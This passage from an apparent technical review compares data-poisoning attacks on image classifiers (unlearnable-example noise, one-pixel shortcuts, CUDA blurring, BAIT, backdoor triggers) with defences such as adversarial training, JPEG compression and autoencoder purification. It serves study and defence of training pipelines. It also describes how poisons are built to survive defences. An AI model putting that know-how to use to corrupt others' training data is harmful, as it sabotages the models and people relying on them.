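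Raising the budget does not by itself slow training, because each update can use the same number of PGD steps. Finding the right budget takes more computation, because each candidate value needs its own training run. Zhu, Yu and Gao report that one adversarial training run on a single GPU takes about 270 minutes for CIFAR-10 and 480 minutes for CIFAR-100. Testing every budget from 8/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255 on CIFAR-10 would take nine runs, or about 40 hours.

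A victim can save time by replacing the ten PGD steps with a single step, but then needs a larger radius for the same protection. Against error-minimizing noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one-step training at 6/255 gave a clean accuracy of 23.70%, compared with 76.53% for ten steps. At 8/255, one-step accuracy rose to 70.78%. Against REM, one-step training reached only 47.16% at 6/255 and needed 12/255 to reach 72.83%. On CIFAR-100, the number of steps made almost no difference against error-minimizing noise. Zhu, Yu and Gao conclude that this defence does not need strong attacks, which is fair with respect to the best achievable accuracy. But a single step often misses the worst perturbation in the ball, so the stated radius overstates what the network has learned to withstand.

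All of these thresholds depend on the poison budget, which the victim does not know and cannot measure from the images without the originals. Underestimating it can sharply reduce robust accuracy. In the Gaussian example, a victim who assumed a poison budget of 0.15 when it was 0.2 would train at 0.25 and end up with a robust accuracy of 4%. Overestimating it lowers clean accuracy, even if the data is unpoisoned.

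### Poisons outside the ℓ∞ ball

The guarantees also assume that the poisoner changes every colour value by at most ε. Some poisons are built under a different limit, which keeps the image recognizable but allows individual colour values to change by much more than any feasible training budget.

The smallest in area comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, who change a single pixel of each image. All images of a class get the same colour at the same position. To choose them, the poisoner tries every position together with the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each either zero or the maximum, which gives 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 candidates for a CIFAR-10 class. Each candidate gets the score

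mean of Δ / variance of Δ

where Δ is the total change that it would cause in the three values of that pixel, and the mean and variance run over the images of the class. The winner is a pixel that changes a lot, and by nearly the same amount, in every image. An example might be a white dot in a place where the class is usually dark. The search uses no neural network.

In standard training, this poison cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.01% to 15.56%, slightly below the 19.58% for error-minimizing noise. The altered training images still contain almost all their useful information, since a network trained on clean data classified 99.52% of them correctly. To test what the poisoned network had learned, Wu and colleagues moved the perturbations onto other images. The network predicted the class the pixel came from in 72.43% of cases, compared with 48.97% for a network trained and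 tested in the same way with error-minimizing noise.

Adversarial training with a small ℓ∞ radius is badly suited to a single-pixel poison. If the poisoner raises a dark pixel by 200 steps, a victim with a training budget of 8/255 can undo only eight of them. Wu and colleagues report that the shortcut survives adversarial training. Their main result is for CIFAR-10-S, a data set whose images carry both the single pixel and error-minimizing noise. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on it scored 10.61%, close to guessing, compared with 83.02% when the images carried only the noise. The pixel must account for most of this difference, but the result does not show how well the pixel would work alone.

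*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), short for "convolution-based unlearnable dataset", blurs the whole image. The poisoner uses a secret seed to draw one small random filter for each class. One randomly placed entry in the filter is 1, and the others are random numbers between 0 and a blur parameter (0.3 for CIFAR-10). Each new pixel is a sum of the old pixels around it, weighted by the filter, and the poisoner then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. A network can learn to recognize the filter and ignore the object.

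Blurring changes an image most at its edges. In a row of pixels that goes from a dark area with value 40 to a bright area with value 200, the filter 0.3, 1, 0.3 changes the last dark pixel to 0.3 × 40 + 40 + 0.3 × 200 = 112. The bright area becomes 320, and rescaling that to 255 reduces the 112 to 89. The dark pixel has still risen by 49 steps, about six times a training budget of 8/255, but the picture only looks blurred and brighter.

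Sadasivan and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two Gaussian classes that differ only in their means, so the best classifier is linear. Filtering the classes differently also gives them different covariances, meaning that neighbouring values vary together more strongly in one class than in the other. The best classifier for the filtered data is quadratic and uses this difference. Clean data lacks this difference, and under some assumptions the quadratic classifier is less accurate on it than the linear one. The analysis covers only standard training, not a victim who perturbs the images.

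On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 18.48% after standard training on CUDA's blurred images. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised this to 44.40%, compared with 89.51% for the same training on clean data. Adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm gave 51.14%. At 4/255, CUDA is only slightly stronger than REM, which leaves accuracy at 48.16%. CUDA should have a greater advantage at larger training budgets and in other norms. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, a victim recovered 78.71% accuracy on REM images by training at 8/255, and 79.65% by training within an ℓ2 radius of 0.75. CUDA is also much faster, taking 10.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 while REM takes 22.6 hours.

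On the 100-class ImageNet subset, models trained on the blurred images reached 40.08% accuracy with ℓ∞ adversarial training and 20.58% with ℓ2 adversarial training. The paper compares these figures with 80.66% for standard training on clean images, so part of the difference arises because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy even on clean images.

The containment argument does not depend on the ℓ∞ norm. If the victim searched over all changes to a single pixel, the search would include the clean version of an image from the one-pixel poison. But the victim has to know which changes to search over, and some are harder to reverse than others. Sadasivan and colleagues tested their blurring poison, CUDA, against a matched defence in which the victim learns a filter for each class to try to undo the blur in the most damaging way. CUDA survived at blur parameters of 0.3 and 0.5, and they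 chose 0.3 for CIFAR-10 because it blurs less.

### Backdoor triggers

Research on backdoors has found the same dependence on the type of perturbation. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner adds a trigger to a small share of the training images so that the trained model assigns any image with the trigger to a class the poisoner chose. The model's accuracy on images without the trigger stays normal. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues tested six such attacks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training.

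When the trigger was a checkerboard patch of 3 × 3 pixels on 0.5% of the images, the attack's success rate rose with the budget of ℓ∞ adversarial training and was 100% at 12/255. It fell to nearly zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 70%. When the trigger was a picture blended into the whole image at 10% opacity, a budget of 4/255 was enough to bring the success rate close to zero. A faint wave pattern over the whole image needed a budget of 12/255 for the same effect.

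Adversarial training can remove some triggers that are far larger than its budget, as it can with some early availability poisons. These thresholds therefore cannot be predicted by checking whether the budget covers the trigger. Blending at 10% opacity can change a colour value by up to 25 steps, which a budget of 4/255 does not cover, and a budget of 16/255 does not cover a checkerboard. One likely reason training still works is that the victim's network can learn the classes from thousands of images without a trigger, whereas a fully poisoned data set has no clean images.

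Gao and colleagues also trained networks on images in which the search moved pixels slightly without changing their colours. This spatial adversarial training distorts a small patch badly. At the lowest budget they tried, it removed the checkerboard backdoor and kept clean accuracy at about 85%, but it could not remove the blended-picture backdoor even at four times that budget. They propose combining several kinds of adversarial perturbation in one training run when the victim does not know the type of trigger.

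## Partly poisoned data, other architectures and other defences

In most of the experiments so far, the poisoner alters every training image and crafts the noise with the same architecture that the victim later trains. The victim starts from random parameters and uses the images as published. Most of the poisons do less damage when the victim mixes in images from other sources, picks a different architecture, processes the images or starts from a pretrained model.

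### Mixed data and its two baselines

Suppose a victim trains a model on a mix of clean and poisoned images. If the model is better than one trained on the clean images alone, the victim has learned something from the poisoned images, so the poison has failed to protect them. If it is worse than one trained on the whole collection before poisoning, the poison has harmed the model, which is what a saboteur wants.

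Fu and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with REM noise of 8/255, made for a simulated training budget of 4/255. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent after adversarial training at two budgets. With no poisoned images, accuracy is 92.37% at 2/255 and 89.51% at 4/255.

| Share poisoned | 2/255, clean part alone | 2/255, whole mixture | 4/255, clean part alone | 4/255, whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
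| 20% | 91.30 | 92.36 | 88.17 | 89.60 |
| 40% | 90.31 | 90.22 | 86.76 | 89.34 |
| 60% | 88.65 | 88.45 | 85.07 | 89.61 |
| 80% | 83.37 | 82.98 | 79.41 | 88.09 |
| 100% | – | 30.69 | – | 48.16 |

At a training budget of 4/255, REM fails by both comparisons. When 80% of the images carry the noise, the victim reaches 88.09% accuracy, compared with 79.41% when it trains on the clean 20% alone. The poisoned images therefore add 8.7 points, only 1.4 fewer than the 10.1 the same images would have added without the noise.

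At 2/255 the noise protects the images that carry it, since the victim gains nothing by including them when they make up 40% or more of the training set. The clean images still work as well as before, so a data owner who can alter only some of the images in a scraper's collection can protect only those.

The ratio of the poison budget to the training budget seems to matter more here than for a fully poisoned set. With noise of 16/255 on 80% of CIFAR-10, a victim who trained at 4/255 got 79.00% accuracy, no better than the 79.41% from the clean fifth alone. A victim who trained at 8/255 got 80.05%, well above the 73.21% from the clean fifth. So a poison budget of twice the training budget is enough to ruin a fully poisoned set, but it doesn't protect the poisoned part of a mixed one. On CIFAR-100, the victim still gains a little from the poisoned images even when the poison budget is four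 times the training budget. With noise of 8/255 on 80% of the images, training at 2/255 gave 52.33%, against 47.99% for the clean part alone.

A plausible reason is that the clean images force the network to learn real features, because no noise pattern can classify them. The network may also learn from the content of the poisoned images, depending on how reliable their noise remains during adversarial training. A search radius of 2/255 barely disturbs the noise, so the network has little left to learn from those images, while a radius of 4/255 weakens the noise enough for the real features to help.

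Robust accuracy is the relevant measure for hypocritical noise. Tao and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-10 images with hypocritically perturbed ones and adversarially trained models on the mix with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training on a fully clean set gives 82.17% clean accuracy and 50.63% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Share poisoned | Clean part alone | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|
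| 20% | 81.60 / 49.78 | 82.72 / 50.56 |
| 40% | 80.33 / 47.17 | 85.29 / 49.20 |
| 60% | 77.11 / 44.95 | 86.46 / 46.98 |
| 80% | 70.99 / 37.99 | 88.30 / 43.66 |
| 90% | 63.90 / 30.65 | 87.49 / 41.51 |
| 100% | – | 88.07 / 37.61 |

With 90% of the images perturbed, the victim's robust accuracy is 41.51%, nine points below the fully clean result, so the sabotage works. But training on the clean 10% alone gives only 30.65%. A competitor who owns those 5,000 clean images gains 11 points of robust accuracy and 24 points of clean accuracy by adding the perturbed ones, so hypocritical noise is poor protection for released data. Tao and colleagues count an attack as effective if the poisoned images add little to what the clean subset gives. By that criterion, the attack fails when most of the data is perturbed, but they defend their result mainly by comparing it with the fully clean set.

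The damage grows faster than the poisoned share. It is about 0.1 points when 20% of the data is poisoned, 1.4 at 40%, 3.7 at 60%, 7.0 at 80% and 13.0 at 100%. Real networks don't show the Gaussian model's sharp threshold, but in both cases an attacker must poison most of the training set to do serious harm.

### Transfer to other architectures

A poisoner rarely knows which network the victim will train. Fu and colleagues generated REM noise with a ResNet-18 and tested it on five architectures, with a poison budget of 8/255 and a training budget of 4/255. The entries are clean accuracies in per cent.

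| Victim | CIFAR-10, clean data | CIFAR-10, REM | CIFAR-100, clean data | CIFAR-100, REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 64.50 | 27.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79 | 40.65 | 66.93 | 26.03 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21 | 48.39 | 68.64 | 25.04 |
| VGG-16 | 87.51 | 65.23 | 57.14 | 48.85 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27 | 81.48 | 53.73 | 54.48 |

REM lowers the accuracy of the three ResNets on CIFAR-10 by 41 to 49 points, but that of VGG-16 by 22 and DenseNet-121 by less than two. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 does slightly better with the poison than without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 itself may be the cause, because it generalizes less well than the others after adversarial training even on clean data. That would not explain VGG-16, which is almost as accurate as ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 but loses about half as much. The noise more likely depends on patterns that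 networks of the ResNet family learn easily. More noise makes the poison somewhat more effective. With both budgets doubled, DenseNet-121 fell from 75.75% to 58.70% on CIFAR-10, a loss of 17 points, while ResNet-18 lost 48.

Stable error-minimizing noise (SEM) seems to have the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues compared it with their colour-shifting poison DUNE, adversarial training on SEM images gave 32.43% accuracy with a ResNet-18 but 65.03% with a VGG-19. SEM's large advantage over REM disappeared on VGG-19, where REM gave 63.54%. DUNE remained effective on both networks, with 24.96% on ResNet-18 and 21.72% on VGG-19, probably because any network can learn a constant colour shift.

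Hypocritical noise transfers between architectures much more evenly than REM. Tao and colleagues crafted it with a ResNet-18 and trained VGG-16, GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV2 and a wide ResNet at 8/255. Robust accuracy under PGD fell by 12.3 to 13.6 points on all five, compared with 13.0 on ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose each time, by as much as ten points on VGG-16. On DenseNet-121, where REM almost failed, robust accuracy dropped from 49.92% to 37.58%. This is probably because hypocritical noise strengthens features that photographs already contain, and different architectures learn many of the same ones. The comparison with REM is inexact because the REM test used a smaller training budget and measured only clean accuracy.

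### Filters and data augmentation

Blurring images before training is a defence that takes little computation. Fu and colleagues applied 3 × 3 pixel filters to REM images and then trained adversarially. With a poison budget of 16/255 and a training budget of 8/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.37% without a filter to 68.70% with a mean filter, 68.19% with Gaussian smoothing and 62.14% with a median filter. Filtering also lowers accuracy when the training data is clean, and the mean filter reduced it from 84.79% to 74.74%. The poison therefore lowered accuracy by about six points with the mean filter, compared with about 48 points without a filter.

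By the containment argument, a mean filter may work so well because it shrinks the noise. The filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block centred on it. Averaging is linear, so filtering a poisoned image gives the filtered clean image plus the filtered noise. The average of nine noise values can never exceed the largest of them, and it is much smaller where neighbouring values have opposite signs. If the filter halves noise of 16/255, a victim who trains at 8/255 searches a ball that again contains the filtered clean image. At smaller training budgets the ball would still be too small, and the filter helped much less there, raising accuracy from 28.31% to 40.32% at 4/255 and from 26.30% to 28.60% at 2/255.

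Smoothing is less effective against hypocritical noise. Tao and colleagues combined several standard techniques with adversarial training at 8/255, and none helped nearly as much as a larger training budget. Gaussian smoothing raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44% to 40.07%, less than half of the way to the 46.99% reached with clean data. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, gave 37.61%, and random noise gave 36.25%. AutoAugment, which applies colour and geometric changes chosen by an automatic search, gave 35.07%, slightly worse than no augmentation.

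Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Unlearnable*, turned augmentation into a defence modelled on adversarial training. Their method, UEraser, solves

min over θ of E[ max over T in A of L(f(T(x); θ), y) ]

where A is a set of image transformations. In place of PGD, the victim draws five random transformations of each image, computes the loss for each and trains on the one with the highest loss. Each transformation changes brightness and contrast in cloud-like fractal patterns, applies a randomly chosen standard operation such as a rotation, and shuffles the three colour channels. These changes can move a colour value by far more than 8/255 while leaving the object recognizable. On CIFAR-10, the victim trains this way for 50 passes through the data and then for another 150 with a single random transformation per image.

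On REM images, Qin and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 33.12% with standard training, 49.17% with adversarial training at 4/255 and 91.02% with UEraser. UEraser still reached 85.49% when it used one random transformation throughout, without searching for the highest loss, so most of the benefit comes from the choice of transformations.

Later tests found that UEraser had a much smaller effect against REM. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, got 64.99%, and Wang and colleagues got 43.34% against REM and 39.29% against SEM. Training length may explain part of the difference. Qin and colleagues note that the simpler version of their method needs more than 150 passes to converge on CIFAR-10, while the usual recipes in the two later papers run for 60 and 80.

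Qin and colleagues also considered a poisoner who knows about UEraser and applies its transformations while crafting the noise, much as REM averages over flips and crops. The best such poison lowered UEraser's accuracy from 93.38% to 89.07%. But they adapted only ordinary error-minimizing noise, and nobody seems to have tried the same with REM or SEM.

### Grayscale and JPEG compression

*Image Shortcut Squeezing*, by Liu and colleagues, argues that simple compression is enough to defeat many availability poisons. The victim converts the images to grayscale or saves them as low-quality JPEG files, then uses standard training. Grayscale removes noise made of colour differences, while JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail within small blocks of the image. On CIFAR-10 images poisoned with REM, grayscale restored clean accuracy to 92.84% and JPEG restored it to 82.28%.

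The JPEG result has held up well. Yu and colleagues measured 84.40% on REM images, about a point below the 85.47% that JPEG gives on clean data, and Wang and colleagues measured 80.99%. The grayscale result has held up less well, with Qin and colleagues reporting 80.78%, Wang and colleagues 66.16% and Yu and colleagues 62.35%. The papers do not explain the spread, but the teams may have tested different noise, since REM's colour patterns depend on how the poisoner trained the crafting model. A victim can't rely on grayscale without knowing the noise in advance.

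Wang and colleagues provide the most recent comparison of several defences on the same poisons. The entries are clean accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is for ECLIPSE, a purification method that uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove random noise from images.

| Defence | REM | SEM | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.81 | 15.94 | 13.26 |
| Adversarial training | 59.12 | 32.43 | 24.96 |
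| UEraser | 43.34 | 39.29 | 19.55 |
| Grayscale | 66.16 | 31.94 | 10.18 |
| JPEG | 80.99 | 81.58 | 28.88 |
| ECLIPSE | 82.05 | 85.82 | 57.49 |

JPEG compression defeats SEM as easily as REM. These poisons are optimized against small worst-case perturbations, which gives little protection against other kinds of change. For a scraper who wants only an accurate model, compressing the images takes less compute than adversarial training and works far better against SEM.

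DUNE withstands JPEG because compression leaves the average colour of an image almost unchanged. A victim who suspects a colour shift can remove most of it by rescaling each image's colour channels. When Wang and colleagues combined this step with JPEG, accuracy on DUNE images rose from 28.88% to 67.97%. This simple defence, matched to the colour shift, clearly undid most of the damage, although they present the result as evidence of robustness because the same treatment gives 80.91% on REM images.

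Compression works less well on larger images. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, JPEG raised accuracy on REM images only from 20.93% to 24.23%, while adversarial training gave 31.65%, grayscale 41.55% and UEraser 51.64%. This is probably because noise patterns can spread over many more pixels in a large image, and JPEG keeps coarse patterns.

The tests of UEraser and compression described here measure only clean accuracy, and the victims do not train adversarially after processing the images. These defences therefore do not help a victim who needs robustness. Some of the tests include a poison called hypocritical, but it is an earlier version, from *Better Safe Than Sorry*, that targets clean accuracy.

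### Purification with generative models

A generative model can try to rebuild each image without its poison before training starts. Yu and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image x into a short random code and reconstructs it as x̂. They train it to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max(KL, limit)

where KL measures how far the distribution of the codes departs from a standard normal distribution. The lower the limit, the less information about the image the code can carry.

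They argue that such a bottleneck suppresses poisons more than other content. Suppose a feature's two class means lie 2δ apart, with a spread of σ within each class, and let r = δ/σ. After the feature is rescaled to zero mean and unit variance, its divergence from a standard normal distribution lies between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²). A strong poison differs clearly between classes and little within them, so its r is large and a tight limit forces the autoencoder to distort it. A real feature that separated the classes as cleanly would also be distorted, but few features of photographs separate them that well.

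A tight limit also blurs the image, so Yu and colleagues purify in two stages. In the first, they set a low limit, which leaves most of the poison in the difference between the image and its reconstruction. They train a second decoder to reproduce this difference from the image's code and a learned vector for its class, and subtract its output from the image. In the second stage, they train a new autoencoder on the results with a higher limit, subtract again, and use the final reconstructions as training data. The method needs no clean images, but to set the limits the victim has to guess roughly how large the poison is.

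On CIFAR-10 with REM noise of 8/255, purification followed by standard training gave a clean accuracy of 86.38%, against 93.29% for clean images put through the same process. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave about the same accuracy, 86.01%. REM was the hardest to remove of the eight poisons tested. Purification did better than the other defences when the noise was raised to 16/255. It still reached 79.18%, while adversarial training at 8/255 fell to 35.41% and AVATAR, a defence based on a diffusion model, fell from 86.06% to 52.26%. AVATAR also requires a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which a real victim is unlikely to have.

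A simpler method, which learns linear noise patterns and projects them out of the images, showed the opposite trend. Its accuracy on REM images rose from 33.81% with noise of 8/255 to 83.10% with noise of 16/255, perhaps because larger noise is easier to find.

On the ImageNet subset, Yu and colleagues report 72.56% accuracy after purifying REM images, close to the 76.78% for clean images after the same process. Their comparison with other defences on that data set is unreliable because the scores for adversarial training and compression against REM, 59.34% and 58.13%, are identical to those for CIFAR-100, which suggests a copying error.

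Purification also works when only some of the images are poisoned. With REM noise on 20% to 80% of CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues used the learned noise patterns to pick out the poisoned images and then purified them. They again measured only clean accuracy, which was 90.86% to 92.51%. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested whether purification removes hypocritical noise well enough for later adversarial training to produce a robust model.

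### Pretrained starting points

Instead of training from random parameters, many practitioners take a network pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own data. Qin and colleagues noticed in 2023 that this weakens a poison. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with ordinary error-minimizing noise gave about 66% accuracy, compared with 22% when training from scratch. They had also enlarged the images for the pretrained network, but enlarging them without pretraining gave only 34%.

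Li, Xu and colleagues studied the effect systematically in *When Priors Backfire* (ICLR, 2026). They replaced the final layer of networks pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned all the parameters on images poisoned with a noise budget of 8/255. The next table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with their own poison, BAIT, in the last column.

| Pretrained network | Clean data | Ordinary noise | REM | BAIT |
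|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10 | 61.82 | 74.46 | 14.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48 | 57.54 | 85.06 | 14.82 |
| VGG-11 | 88.39 | 80.90 | 63.32 | 22.14 |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17 | 63.31 | 61.05 | 20.32 |

On the pretrained ResNet-50, REM lowers accuracy by less than two points, even though the victim does no adversarial training. Li and colleagues explain that a pretrained network already has features that separate the classes, so it can fit the labels from the content of the images and relies less on the noise. To support this, they replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with random ones, step by step, and accuracy on the poisoned data fell steadily. Accuracy also depends on the pretraining data. With REM on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 60.88%, while one pretrained on house numbers reached 37.91%.

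Li and colleagues may have used a version of REM noise that does not survive adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on REM images, they list an accuracy of 15.18%, the same figure that Fu and colleagues give for noise made with a simulated training budget of zero. If Li and colleagues used that version throughout, their results are weaker evidence about noise built for a larger simulated budget. They also remade REM with a pretrained crafting model, which made the noise stronger, but the victim still reached 56.08% accuracy.

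BAIT is their answer to the problem. The poisoner gives each class its own noise pattern and solves two linked problems. Let x be an image of class i, and let j be a different class:

θ* = the θ that minimizes E[ L(f(x + δᵢ; θ), i) ]

min over δ of E[ L(f(x + δⱼ; θ*), j) ]

The first line simulates the victim, who fine-tunes a pretrained network on correctly labelled images that carry the noise of their own class. In the second, the poisoner adds the noise of class j to an image of class i and adjusts the noise until the network classifies the image as j. For this to work, the noise has to outweigh the image's own features. REM noise lacks this property, since the network rarely predicted the noise's class when Liu, Chen and Zhang moved the noise to other images.

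The poisoner approximates the victim's training with a single update and computes how the noise changes the result. During crafting, the poisoner targets increasingly difficult wrong classes, starting with the one that has the highest predicted probability, then moving to random ones and finally to the one with the lowest. Accuracy on the pretrained ResNet-18 was 23.68% with only the easiest targets and 14.40% with the full sequence. The published images keep their correct labels, and each carries the noise made for its class.

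BAIT also withstands compression better than REM. On the pretrained ResNet-18, with JPEG at a quality setting of 50, clean accuracy was 17.12% with BAIT and 78.34% with REM, compared with 80.03% for unpoisoned images. Accuracy with BAIT recovered to 68.08% only at the harshest setting, 10. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how well BAIT would work against a victim who fine-tunes adversarially. Its use of one noise pattern per class may also be a weakness, because Yu and colleagues found such patterns easier to estimate and subtract than noise that varies by image.
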